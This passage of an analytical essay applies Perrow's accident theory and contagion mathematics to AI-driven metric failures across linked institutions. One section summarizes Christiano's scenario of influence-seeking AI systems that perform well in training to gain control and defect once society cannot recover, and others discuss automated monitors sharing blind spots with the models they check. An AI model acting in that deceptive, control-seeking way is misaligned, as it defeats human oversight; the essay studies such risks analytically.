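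This pressure does not determine what happens to any particular measure. John and colleagues mention school grades, which seem to have inflated because schools award higher grades and the people who rely on them then demand higher ones. Some measures remain informative as they inflate, because the best candidates can still score highest.

### Using one another's outputs

Bianchi and colleagues mention a case in which police arrested an innocent man after a translation system turned "Good morning" into "Attack them". The police had used another organization's output as their input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern among AI agents that work across organizational boundaries. One agent makes a mistake, the next accepts it as valid input, and the consequences often broaden at each step.

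Institutions can also go wrong together without passing anything on. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple model of this, called accidental steering. Several agents push on the same system. Up to some level $a$, raising the metric serves the goal, and beyond $a$ it does harm. Agent $i$ can move the metric by $\alpha_i$, with

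$$\alpha_i < a \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i > a.$$

Suppose borrowers in a town can safely take on ten more units of debt, and four lenders each lend them three. Each lender is well within the limit, but the total of twelve exceeds it. Testing any one lender's model would reveal nothing wrong, and cutting the links between the lenders or giving them different software might not help.

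How much this matters depends on how many connections an AI system has to other systems. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expect AI systems to pose less severe risks when they operate in closed settings or have few such connections.

### Losing delay, substitutes and discretion

Maas makes the most direct case that automation tightens coupling. AI systems in financial trading, computer security and war can act faster than the reactors and aircraft that Perrow studied, so an error is hard to stop even after somebody notices it, and a human supervisor may be too slow to intervene.

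Bianchi and colleagues were less certain. They wrote in 2023 that AI models were "not tightly coupled", because few systems fed one model's output into another. Yet they say in their introduction that AI already meets Perrow's criteria, and they later list language applications that consist of chains of models. Their observation is also dated. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* was offering a framework for deploying agents across organizational boundaries. But a chain of models does not necessarily couple institutions tightly. If an insurer's model receives a bill within a second but the insurer pays after thirty days, there is still a month of slack.

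*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) offers a reason why institutions would give up that month. In its story, companies adopt software that manages staff and negotiates deals. The most automated companies close deals fastest, and the others have to follow or fall behind. Banks run by people become too slow for these companies, so they move to digital currencies or, in another version, the banks automate too. It hardly matters which job or company is automated first, because the competitive pressure is the same whoever takes each step. Persuading a single company to slow down would therefore change little.

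Critch adds that tight coupling can lead to more tight coupling, since people often fix a problem in one tight link by adding another. For example, once the insurer pays overnight, the hospital can run with less cash, but it then needs a lender that also responds overnight. Critch's story ends in human extinction and contains no data on how strong the competitive pressure is, so it is better evidence that the mechanism is coherent than that its effect is large.

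Maas also identifies places where the mechanism is weak. When an algorithm advises on a prison sentence, courts and prisons take time to act on the advice, which leaves room to spot errors. The delay is already part of how the institution works and doesn't have to be added as a safety measure. However, having a person in the process doesn't guarantee discretion. Maas notes that operators of the Patriot missile system approved even incorrect requests out of habit. An insurer could keep all its reviewers and still lose the buffer they provided if they fell into the same habit.

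### Adding hidden interactions

Kolt and colleagues find feedback loops throughout the use of AI. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and it then uses those prices in its next predictions. Developers also train models on text that earlier models generated, so errors may compound from one generation to the next. Manheim describes one that directly affects metrics, in which a system helps produce the data used to validate it. For example, when software predicts more crime in certain neighbourhoods, police patrol them more heavily and find more crime, and the new figures seem to confirm the prediction.

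Many companies adapt the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to their own uses, which exposes them to the same failures. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes similarity between agents as most dangerous when they also trust each other, because each then relies on the others even when their actions do harm. Maas adds that the inner workings of many models are so opaque that operators may not know what a near miss would look like. They would then lose the warnings that other industries learn from. Monitoring software might help, but it also adds parts that can fail without anyone noticing.

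Complexity and coupling need not rise together, though. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) restates Perrow's theory as a trade-off in which centralizing a system makes it simpler but more tightly coupled, and decentralizing it does the reverse. If the hospital, insurer, rating firm and lender all rent the same model, engineers have only one model to study, but a single fault affects all four institutions. If each builds its own, the faults are separate, but the interactions between the models are harder to predict. The worst arrangement is probably one shared model in four roles that depend on one another, because the institutions then share the same faults and have many ways to affect one another.

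### From fast errors to uncorrected ones

Even if all of this is right, automation might speed up correction as much as errors, so the conclusion follows only if there is some reason to expect correction to lag. Maas suggests that companies may keep incidents to themselves for fear of revealing how their systems work. Another possible reason is that the event that causes the errors may also disable the checks.

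Christiano describes a cascade of this second kind. A local shock causes a few automated systems to fail, and their failures make the shock worse. This pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained on, so they fail too, and frightened people add mistakes of their own. Chan's work supports part of this account. Bianchi and colleagues report Chan's warning that models can perform badly on data unlike their training data. An automated check is or contains a model too, so it could fail in the same unfamiliar conditions.

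Christiano calls the event a "correlated automation failure". The phrase comes from the half of the post about influence-seeking systems, AI systems that perform well in training because doing so gains them more control. Christiano expects them to stop behaving as intended once society could no longer recover from a correlated failure. The half about proxies describes a much slower failure, perhaps with no moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Christiano sees the two as continuous, because there is no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. Failures could spread in the same way among billing and credit models, since that doesn't require hidden motives. The claim that nobody could recover afterwards is harder to apply to these models, because it depends largely on the influence-seeking systems that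 remain, whereas a hospital can normally switch off a bad billing model.

### How a metric failure differs from a broken part

A failing metric can produce excellent readings, whereas the stuck valve at Three Mile Island eventually produced readings that puzzled the operators. In the invented hospital case, inflated bills raise revenue, pass the insurer's check and earn the hospital a better grade. If the institutions use the same model, their agreement makes the problem harder to see. *Scaling sameness*, a Gradient Institute article on AI agents, says that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." Every agent reaches the same answer with high confidence, and none flags a problem.

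A bad metric can persist for years, unlike a broken pump, which usually forces somebody to act. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how an organization comes to regard breaches of its safety norms as normal because they repeatedly don't lead to disaster. This can happen without anyone weighing the risk and deciding to accept it.

A long calm can also make the equipment itself worse. Williams and Yampolskiy describe adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. In steady conditions, the controller gets too little information to estimate those settings correctly, so they drift, and after a long stable period it suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, and the controller settles down again. A credit model repeatedly retrained on data from quiet years might go wrong in a similar way, but the first data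 useful for correcting it could come from a wave of defaults.

John and colleagues suggest that a persistent proxy failure may indicate slack in the pressures that would otherwise correct it, which complicates the case for slack. Having plenty of cash lets a hospital hold back a suspicious payment, but it also lets the hospital keep using a misleading score.

Valves stick mostly because of wear and chance, but optimization finds the situations in which a metric fails. John and colleagues argue that it steers people towards conditions in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal, as when Hanoi's rat bounty made it worthwhile to breed rats. Manheim gives the example of electricity markets that set prices with a known optimization method. An owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance so that the method produces a favourable price, as the energy company Enron legally did.

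Several of Perrow's conclusions still hold despite these differences. Tight coupling still spreads a fault before anyone understands it, and safeguards can still fail for the same reason as the thing they guard. Dung and Mai make the second point about layers of AI safety techniques, whose success depends on how uncorrelated their failures are. Perrow's view that system accidents may be quite rare is harder to apply here, because it relies on accidents needing unlucky coincidences, and a process that searches for weaknesses can cause accidents without them.

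Perrow's chart is also a poor guide to where metrics will fail. Perrow puts universities in the loosely coupled half, yet John and colleagues list academic publishing among their cases of proxy failure. The chart is more useful for judging whether a failure will spread. Looser coupling is also a less complete remedy for metric failures than for reactor accidents. Delay gives reactor operators time to make sense of strange readings, but a failing metric may not produce any. An extra month helps only if somebody spends part of it checking whether the goal is being met, for example by reading patients' records.

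### Proxies inside proxies

Most institutions contain proxies at several levels. A hospital's owners may judge it by profit, its managers may judge departments by revenue, and the departments may judge their clerks by the number of bills they process. John and colleagues call such arrangements nested hierarchies, where whoever sets the target at one level is chasing a target from the level above. They argue that pressure from above limits how far a lower proxy can drift. If a company pays its sales staff a bonus for each telephone call, they will soon make pointless calls. But the company has to earn a profit, so it will either notice the wasted money and change the bonus or lose business to a competitor that did. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longer and reach further where those who set the targets face little pressure themselves, as in some human institutions.

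This is probably the best general reason to expect most metric failures to stay small, though it applies less well between institutions than within one. Pressure from above pulls the lower proxy towards the higher one, which may itself differ from the real goal. The hospital's profit target doesn't stop the drift in diagnosis codes, because inflated bills are profitable. The insurer's profit target should stop it, because the insurer pays those bills, unless it can recover the money through higher premiums. A hierarchy therefore tends to contain errors that harm it, but can let through errors that harm only others.

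Automation can also make problems develop too quickly for existing checks. Annual accounts can help people correct a bonus scheme that goes wrong over several years, but they arrive late for a model that changes its behaviour every week. The four institutions in the example form a ring with no common owner, so only an outsider such as a government regulator could put pressure on all of them.

### How automation could loosen coupling

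Automation might also make cascades less likely, because the speed that worries Maas allows more frequent checks. If billing and records systems exchange outputs daily, an auditor who compares bills with patients' records once a quarter leaves about ninety exchanges between checks, while software that does so every night leaves one. Kolt and colleagues take cascades seriously, but think that manual oversight may not work at the scale required and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. Maas also leaves open whether newer AI could be a more reliable monitor, perhaps by recognizing "signatures of failure" in other systems.

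Software can also reveal hidden interactions. Williams and Yampolskiy describe Pandora, which predicts the errors of an image-captioning system made up of an object detector, a language model and a component that ranks the captions. Pandora accounts for how small errors in separate parts add up to a failure, and it uses a decision tree that people can read. In another project, a model generated plain-language explanations of why a simulated household robot had failed. About 90 percent of the explanations were right, and they helped inexperienced users correct the failure. An insurer can test a new model on last year's claims before relying on it, whereas engineers can't put a working refinery through thousands of accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy warn, however, that a wrong explanation can be worse than an alarm with no explanation. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure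 gauges added to the confusion.

Automation could also make substitution easier. Maas notes that AI is more flexible than a nuclear plant, and recommends variety among deployed systems to protect against sudden crashes. An insurer that distrusts its claims model could switch to another supplier's, or run both and have staff examine the claims on which they disagree. Restoring delay need not be difficult either. Bianchi and colleagues propose a confirmation screen for a car whose language model can operate the brakes and steering. Connections between agents are also useful. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* treats too little communication as a risk in itself, because agents may then fail at their joint task.

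The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that institutions may remain slow to automate high-stakes work, which would give checks time to develop alongside the automation. Maas adds that everybody involved in healthcare, transport and infrastructure has an interest in safe operation, so even rivals may share lessons. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points to institutions such as US air traffic control that have long provided hazardous services safely, though air traffic control may owe much of its safety record to loose coupling.

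In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argues that a decline under bad proxies would not last long. People who had fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly does what they want, would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the pursuit of clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, Shulman expects they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano, who proposed the cascade scenario, did not think it the most likely future. Earlier in the exchange, he had put the median outcome at one in which people solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

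These are good reasons to reject the claim that automation must produce cascades. But how much protection automated checks offer depends heavily on what they have in common with the systems they check. A checker that runs on the same model as the billing software is like the second inspector trained from the same manual, and its success rate in use could be far below its score on a varied test set. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the same warning about agents that share blind spots. Using a different model would help, and so would giving the checker information that the billing software did not produce. The checker will also be scored, perhaps on the number of bills it flags, and its owner will be tempted to optimize that score.

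### Observations that would separate the two views

Both sides accept that automation makes outputs travel faster. They disagree about how institutions use the extra speed, and researchers could observe most of that use.

| What to observe | If automation tightens coupling | If automation loosens coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges of outputs between an error and its correction | More than before automation | Fewer than before |
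| Time saved by faster processing | Deadlines shorten and reserves shrink | Some of the time goes into checking |
| Errors that automated checks miss | Mostly the errors the checked model tends to make | Largely unrelated to that model's errors |
| Replacing a faulty model | Slow, because other institutions have built around it | Quick, and staff have practised it |
| Human reviewers | Approve almost everything | Catch a useful share of bad outputs |
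| Cost of a metric failure | Falls mainly on other institutions | Falls mainly on the institution responsible |

Some of these are easy to test. An insurer can add a few known bad claims to the reviewers' queue and count how many they stop, or disconnect its claims model for an afternoon and see whether payments continue. Counting the exchanges between an error and its correction is harder, because an institution's records leave out the errors that its metrics miss. Someone would have to draw a random sample of decisions, including those that every system approved, and compare them with what happened to the patients or borrowers.

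## Mathematical models of how errors spread

Each exchange of outputs before an error is caught gives it another chance to spread, and a short equation gives the condition under which it grows. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived the equation in *From Spark to Fire* for teams of AI agents that read one another's messages. It doesn't require the members to be software, so it also applies to the invented hospital, insurer, rating firm and lender. The values in the equation have to come from elsewhere, and those used below for these four institutions are also invented.

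### When small errors grow

For a single error, such as the inflated diagnosis code, $s_I$ is the probability that the insurer currently relies on it. In each round (one exchange of outputs), an institution that has the error removes it with probability $d$, which covers every means of removal, from an employee's second look to an outside audit. Each source that has the error passes it on with probability $b$.

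The insurer takes in the hospital's bills and the rating firm's grade. It avoids catching the error only if neither source passes it on, so its probability in the next round is

$$s_I' = (1-d)\,s_I + (1-s_I)\bigl[1-(1-b\,s_H)(1-b\,s_R)\bigr].$$

While the probabilities are small, any two of them multiplied together are negligible, which leaves

$$s_I' \approx (1-d)\,s_I + b\,(s_H + s_R).$$

The equations for the other three institutions have the same form, because each also has two sources. If all four start with the same probability $s$, the next round's probability is $(1-d+2b)\,s$. The error therefore spreads if $2b$ is greater than $d$.

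Most networks are less regular than this, and then the 2 gives way to $r$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who uses whose outputs. Roughly, $r$ is the number of sources per institution, with more weight on the well-connected ones, and it always lies between the smallest and the largest number of sources that any member has. The general condition is

$$\text{growth factor} = 1-d+b\,r, \qquad \text{so errors grow at first when } b\,r > d.$$

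The words "at first" matter because growth slows once most institutions have the error and few remain to catch it.

### The four institutions at two speeds

Suppose $b$ is 0.2, the institutions exchange outputs monthly, and their staff correct half of all errors each month. The growth factor is then $1-0.5+0.4=0.9$, so errors die out.

Now the institutions automate and exchange outputs every hour, but people still correct errors at the old pace. A month has 720 hours, so the hourly $d$ must satisfy $(1-d)^{720}=0.5$, which gives $d \approx 0.001$. The growth factor rises to about 1.4 per hour.

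| Exchange | Correction | $d$ per round | Growth factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Half of errors each month | 0.5 | 0.9 a month | Errors die out |
| Hourly | Half of errors each month | 0.001 | 1.4 an hour | Errors grow a hundredfold in about 14 hours |
| Hourly | Half of errors each hour | 0.5 | 0.9 an hour | Errors die out |

A hundredfold increase would turn a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each institution into a one-in-100 chance. If the hospital certainly has the error at the start, the approximation for small probabilities no longer holds, but the full equation gives each of the other three a more than 90 percent chance of having it after ten hours. The risk grows even though the staff are as good at their jobs as they were before automation. To keep it steady, someone or something would have to correct half of all errors about every 80 minutes.

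Errors that die out can still do a lot of damage. A hospital that has no links and corrects half of its errors each month would spend two months in error on average ($1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots$). In the ring, the same initial error can cause up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$ institution-months of error in total. Links can therefore multiply the total time in error by as much as five without ever setting off a runaway cascade.

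The alarming result in the middle row of the table depends on the questionable assumption that a source is as likely to pass on the error in an hourly exchange as in a monthly one. If the 20 percent chance were instead spread over the month's 720 exchanges, $b$ would be about 0.0003 an hour, and errors would die out despite the faster exchange. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the error. Speed is dangerous when each exchange gives the error a new chance to be accepted. For example, a drifting billing model sends new inflated bills every hour, and the insurer might accept any of them. But if the insurer's software has already rejected a particular wrong entry, it will probably reject the same entry an hour later.

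### Chains, hubs and repeated evidence

The condition also fails badly for some simple networks. Suppose the hospital sends bills to the insurer, the insurer's payments determine the rating firm's grade, and the grade determines the lender's terms, with nothing flowing back. In a one-way chain like this, $r$ is zero and the growth factor is $1-d$, which suggests that errors can only shrink. Yet if each link passes on an error 90 percent of the time, the hospital's error has a 73 percent chance of reaching the lender in three rounds. When Xie and colleagues tested a chain of AI agents, 92 percent of the agents ended up adopting the planted error.

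A hub widens the gap. If one rating firm supplies grades to 100 lenders and receives no data from them, $r$ is again zero, but at $b=0.2$ one bad grade misleads about 20 lenders in the next round.

The eigenvalue measures whether errors build up as they go around loops. It is the right measure for the ring of four, where better grades lead to lighter review and then to more inflated bills. For suppliers whose customers send nothing back, a regulator would do better to count the institutions downstream and estimate how likely an error is to reach each one.

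The equation also gives every link the same $b$ and assumes that each source has an independent chance of passing on its error. In the invented case, the lender looks at larger billings and a better grade, which both come from the same inflated bills. If the lender's software evaluates them by the same criteria, then when one error fails to spread to the lender, the other is less likely to spread too, and the equation overestimates the spread. But the lender may instead require both good signs before it extends more credit. Then neither source has any effect alone, and no value of $b$ describes the link properly.

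### Thresholds

*Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* distinguishes simple from complex contagion. In simple contagion, every contact has the same independent chance of passing something on, as in most models of disease. In complex contagion, an individual changes only after a critical number of exposures.

The sociologist Duncan Watts introduced the standard model of complex contagion in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). He wanted to explain why large cascades are rare, and why the shocks that start them look just like shocks that do nothing. Each member of the network switches from 0 to 1 once at least a fraction $\phi$ of its $k$ neighbours have switched. It then stays at 1, so the model contains no correction.

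Suppose each institution in the ring of four accepts an unusual figure only when both of its sources support it. If only the hospital is wrong, the insurer and the lender still have an accurate grade from the rating firm, so neither accepts the unusual figure. Under this rule, no single error can spread. But if the hospital and the rating firm are wrong together, the insurer and the lender each have two sources that support the error, and in the next round all four institutions are wrong.

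In a large random network, a small disturbance can spread at first only through members that a single neighbour can tip, which means members with $k \le 1/\phi$. Watts calls these vulnerable. Whether they carry a cascade across the network comes down to counting. Let $p_k$ be the share of members with $k$ neighbours, $z$ the average number of neighbours, and $\rho_k$ the probability that a member with $k$ neighbours is vulnerable. A random link leads to a member with $k$ neighbours with probability $k\,p_k/z$, since well-connected members sit at the end of more links. If that member tips, it has $k-1$ other links along which to pass the disturbance. Large cascades become possible when each step leads on average to more than one further step:

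$$\sum_k \frac{k\,p_k}{z}\,\rho_k\,(k-1) > 1.$$

*Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) reaches the same condition by asking whether a tiny disturbance grows, which is also how $b\,r > d$ arises.

Adding links has two opposite effects on this sum. It raises $k(k-1)$, which provides more routes, but lowers $\rho_k$, because one neighbour out of twenty is less likely to reach a node's threshold than one out of three. So large cascades occur only in networks dense enough to carry them but sparse enough for them to start. Disease models have no such upper limit on density, because extra contacts make an epidemic easier to start. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reports that on random networks an infection spreads widely when its transmission rate is above $1/z$, whereas a threshold cascade needs $\phi$ to be below $1/z$.

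The dense edge of the window is the worrying part because large cascades there are rare but can spread through the whole network. Nearly every shock dies out almost immediately because it meets members that one neighbour can't tip. In Watts's simulation near this edge, with 1,000 members and about six neighbours each, only one shock in 1,000 trials started a large cascade, so a supervisor who had watched the first few hundred shocks would reasonably have called the network stable. That cascade reached every member because, once the vulnerable members had switched, the others had several switched neighbours instead of one and tipped as well.

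This affects which institutions are worth watching. Near the sparse edge, the best-connected members are far more likely than average ones to set off a cascade. Near the dense edge, they have no special role, and average members are the more likely triggers because there are more of them. Watts also found that large cascades occur over a wider range of conditions when members' thresholds vary more. The usual advice to diversify is therefore safer for models than for standards of evidence. Using a variety of models protects institutions against a shared fault, but varied standards for accepting evidence leave some gullible members from which an error can spread.

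The window applies only to small disturbances. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulations in which large cascades occur well inside the region where Watts's theory rules them out. These cascades can occur when enough members have already switched at the start, and some nearly die out before spreading rapidly. A fault in shared software can easily make many institutions go wrong at once, so a network that looks safe under Watts's condition may still be vulnerable to a shared fault.

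### Balance sheets, and why dense networks can mislead

Financial economists have studied thresholds in more detail, because a bank's threshold follows from its accounts. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, adapted Watts's method to banks that lend to one another. Each bank spreads its loans to other banks evenly over $j$ borrowers and has a capital buffer $K$. If $A$ is the total it has lent to other banks and it recovers nothing from a borrower that fails, one failure costs it $A/j$. The bank fails in turn if

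$$\frac{A}{j} > K.$$

Suppose a bank has lent 20 million to other banks and has 3 million in capital. With five equal borrowers, the failure of one costs it 4 million and ruins it. With ten, it loses 2 million and survives, but a second failure would ruin it. In a densely linked system, banks that survive the first round of failures are more likely to have two failed borrowers in the next. Gai and Kapadia conclude that more links make contagion less likely but potentially much wider when it happens. They say nobody should have been reassured that the system withstood fairly large shocks before 2007.

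The buffer $K$ is a form of slack, and it appears directly in the condition for failure. Competition may reduce these buffers, but Gai and Kapadia hold each bank's balance sheet fixed while failures spread. They also assume that links form at random and that banks have no time to react during a crisis. That last assumption is reasonable for a sudden panic but harder to defend for metric failures that develop over months, when an institution has time to call its sources.

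Economists have long disagreed about whether dense links make a financial system safer. In a model by Allen and Gale from 2000, which Gai and Kapadia summarize, four banks that all hold claims on one another each take a small loss and survive, while four banks with fewer counterparties can fail one after another. The opposing view is that more links give losses more ways to spread. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed that dense connections make a network more stable when shocks are small, but spread losses and make it more fragile when shocks exceed a certain size. In an earlier version of the paper, the result also depended on the number of shocks.

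A simplified case shows why there is a tipping point. Ten institutions each have reserves of 2 and fail if they lose more than that. They can either share every loss equally among all ten or form two separate groups of five, each sharing only its own losses.

| Loss | All ten share it | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None fail (0.8 each) | None fail (1.6 each) |
| 15 | None fail (1.5 each) | Five fail (3 each) |
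| 30 | Ten fail (3 each) | Five fail (6 each) |

Full sharing is at least as safe for losses up to 20, and it saves five institutions when the loss is between 10 and 20. Above 20, it causes five institutions to fail that would otherwise have survived. An institution that looked only at losses below 20 would reasonably conclude that it should join the larger pool.

How well the banking results apply to metrics depends on whether the links carry losses or information. If ten institutions split a loss of 10 million equally, each loses 1 million, but if a hospital sends a wrong diagnosis code to ten institutions, all ten receive the whole error. The banking results apply best where an institution averages many inputs, so that one bad figure among twenty barely changes the result, or where the error has already turned into a financial loss. They apply poorly where a single input can trigger an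 action, such as a fraud alert that freezes an account. There, each extra source adds another chance of error, and the growth condition is a better guide.

### One model in ten institutions

All of these models start with an error in one or a few places and follow it along links. Institutions with a common exposure, such as reliance on the same model, can fail together without any links between them. Ten institutions that use independent models, each wrong 5 percent of the time, will almost never all be wrong at once, but if they share a better model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, all ten will be wrong whenever it is.

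| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more are wrong | About 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 |

On average, the shared model is five times better, and any one of the ten institutions would be right to prefer it. Whether the group should prefer it depends on how the harm from errors adds up. If ten simultaneous errors do ten times the harm of one, sharing is clearly better. It is worse only if ten simultaneous failures do more than about five times the harm of ten separate ones. That is probably false for misprinted invoices but may well be true for hospitals, since patients can go elsewhere when one emergency department closes but not when all ten do.

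The table does not account for the fact that disagreement among independent models is a warning when one of them goes wrong. But the left-hand column is too optimistic, because developers train models on similar data and no real set of ten is fully independent.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both at the US Federal Reserve, prove a general version of this result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They apply methods from bank supervision to a fleet, a population of AI agents built on one foundation model. In their model, the harm done by each agent is the sum of a part that is independent across agents, with an average of $\mu$, and a shock of size $M$ that hits every agent at once with probability $p$. They measure risk by the average harm per agent in the worst 5 percent of episodes, which banks call expected shortfall.

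With $\mu = 0.15$, $M = 1$ and $p = 0.03$, the average harm is 0.18. In a very large fleet the independent parts average out, so an episode costs each agent about 0.15 without the shock and 1.15 with it. Out of every hundred episodes, three include the shock. The worst five therefore contain those three and two ordinary ones, and their average is

$$\frac{3(1.15)+2(0.15)}{5}=0.75.$$

Adding more agents doesn't reduce this figure. Without a common shock, the average over the worst 5 percent would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew. The difference between the two figures is the minimum risk that a shared model creates, however large the fleet.

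Contagion is a separate part of their analysis, with a different remedy. Agents form a random network with $c$ neighbours on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem to each neighbour with probability $q$. If $cq$ is below 1, outbreaks stay tiny. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a fraction $S$ of the fleet, where

$$S = 1-e^{-cqS}.$$

This is essentially the growth condition again, with $q$ covering everything a link transmits before somebody stops the error. At $cq=2$, an outbreak reaches about 80 percent of the agents. If the operator divides the fleet into four isolated segments, an outbreak in one segment reaches at most 20 percent of the agents, or 5 percent with sixteen segments. An attacker who starts an outbreak in every segment can still reach about 80 percent.

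Segmentation of this kind does not lower the floor, because a bad update reaches every segment directly from the supplier, however well the operator has isolated the agents from one another. Reducing the share of agents that depend on the common model does lower it, as does removing the agents' ability to take the harmful action. In Nagaraj and Lee's numerical example for irreversible harms, the floor is 0.30 when every agent is exposed, and their formula gives 0.16 when half are. They also call reducing exposure in this way "segmentation", although it changes what the agents run on rather than which agents they communicate with.

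They also argue that monitoring can't lower the floor for irreversible harms, but this follows largely from their assumption that review acts only after the irreversible action. The result applies to a payment that nobody can recall or a treatment that has already done harm. It has little bearing on an inflated bill, which an insurer can dispute the next month.

Running different models isn't always enough. Nagaraj and Lee analyse agents that share no model, prompt or tool but adjust their behaviour to the average of their peers. Independent errors still average out in a large fleet if that deference is constant, but if agents defer more when conditions are bad, their behaviour moves together and part of the floor returns. In their example, the worst 5 percent of episodes average 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall. They note that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents become more deferential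 under stress.

Another result is that auditing one kind of link at a time can miss the risk of an outbreak. Trouble can spread through technical links, such as shared passwords, but also when one agent persuades another to do something. If the technical links give a ratio of 0.8, the network passes an audit. If persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the fleet. Adding the ratios is valid only if a persuaded agent spreads trouble as readily as a hacked one. Otherwise the larger ratio, here 0.8, determines the risk, and this network would be safe.

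The contagion threshold assumes a random network and independent transmission along each link. This part of the analysis is also static, so it only coarsely represents whether an error spreads before it is corrected, though later chapters move to continuous time and model monitoring and intervention while the agents run. Nagaraj and Lee expect a more realistic network to have a threshold too, though not at exactly the same value. They chose every number for illustration rather than estimating it from data. The structure of the argument is solid, because a risk that hits everyone at once doesn't shrink when the group grows. However, the height of this floor on risk is unknown for any actual group of institutions, and it could be low enough that a shared model is worth having.

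### The missing measurements

Applying any of these models to real institutions would require knowing who relies on whose outputs, how often an error gets through each link, how quickly institutions correct errors, how much agreement they require before acting, and how often a shared model fails for everyone. Nobody has published such a set of figures for institutions that use AI. Xie and colleagues fitted $b$ and $d$ to small teams of AI agents, where they could plant an error and read every message.

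Banking shows how much work even the first item takes. In 2008 Gai and Kapadia complained that policymakers had little information about the actual links between financial firms. Central banks have since collected much more, and *Solvency distress contagion risk*, by Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, could study contagion on a network of real exposures between banks. Links between automated systems may be harder to trace. A loan is recorded on two balance sheets, but when a lender's software reads a rating firm's grade, the only record may be a line in a server log.

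*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) comes closest to measuring the coupling that AI produces. It covers 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025, finds that banks tend to be more profitable when similar banks adopt generative AI, and concludes that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". But it identifies adopters by AI terms in their regulatory filings and links banks by similarity in size. Profits could move together in this way without errors passing between banks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, which considers interacting AI more broadly, describes research on systemic risk as just beginning and identifies risks by constructing scenarios.

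How often a shared model fails for everyone may be the hardest quantity to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none. They add that more records of the same kind wouldn't be enough, because if a hundred institutions go wrong in the same week, the total looks much the same whether errors spread between them, they shared a faulty model or they copied their peers. Separating these causes requires variation that the institutions didn't choose. A software supplier could provide it by updating a random half of its customers a week before the rest. If the update contained a fault, errors that week only among the updated customers would point to common exposure, and errors among institutions that trade with them but hadn't updated would point to contagion.

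## Mathematical models of how competition uses up slack

The contagion models treat each institution's buffers as fixed. Gai and Kapadia's banks enter a crisis with a given amount of capital, and the staff in the ring of four correct a given share of errors. In practice somebody chooses these amounts and usually has to answer for costs too. Economists, physicists and engineers have modelled what happens to slack under pressure to cut costs. Some derive the loss of slack from firms' choices, while others assume it and work out the consequences.

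### Why a buffer looks like waste

Suppose the hospital in the invented example keeps a cash reserve that costs it 60,000 a year. Each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that the insurer's payments stop for a month. When that happens, the reserve saves the hospital 800,000 in emergency borrowing and saves its lender, suppliers and patients another 1.2 million. On average, the reserve is worth 100,000 a year to everyone together, which is more than it costs, but only 40,000 of that goes to the hospital, so the hospital loses 20,000 a year by keeping it. Economists call the 60,000 that goes to the others an externality, a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than the person deciding.

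Even if the hospital received the whole benefit, it might still cut the reserve. There is a 60 percent chance of ten years without an interruption, and the accounts would then show 600,000 spent and nothing gained. A manager who judged the reserve by that record would cut it, and so would a program trained on the same record.

In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2021) identify three externalities in firms' decisions about how reliable to be. Two lead firms to spend too little on reliability, because a firm captures only part of its product's value to consumers and because its reliability also benefits the firms that buy from it and their customers. The third gives firms a reason to hold more slack than society needs, because a firm that keeps running while its rivals are down takes their sales. In the model, the first two outweigh the third, so firms underinvest.

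### Firms that choose their own reliability

In the model of Elliott and colleagues, every firm needs $m$ different inputs made to its own specification, and has $n$ possible suppliers for each. A link to a supplier works with probability $x$, which the firm can raise by spending money on the relationship, for example by visiting the supplier's factory or querying odd instructions. If a fraction $r$ of suppliers can produce, a given supplier delivers with probability $xr$. All $n$ suppliers of one input fail with probability $(1-xr)^n$, and the firm needs at least one working supplier for every input, so it can produce with probability

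$$r' = \bigl(1-(1-xr)^n\bigr)^m.$$

The same calculation applies to its customers, with $r'$ in place of $r$, and so on down the chain. With two inputs and two suppliers of each, the critical value of $x$ is 27/32, or about 0.84. In a very long chain, about 79 percent of firms can produce when links are slightly stronger than this, and almost none can when links are slightly weaker.

The drop is less steep in short chains. In a four-stage chain, weakening the links from 0.85 to 0.80 lowers the share of working firms from 90 to 78 percent. The result therefore matters most for products with many stages of production, such as airliners.

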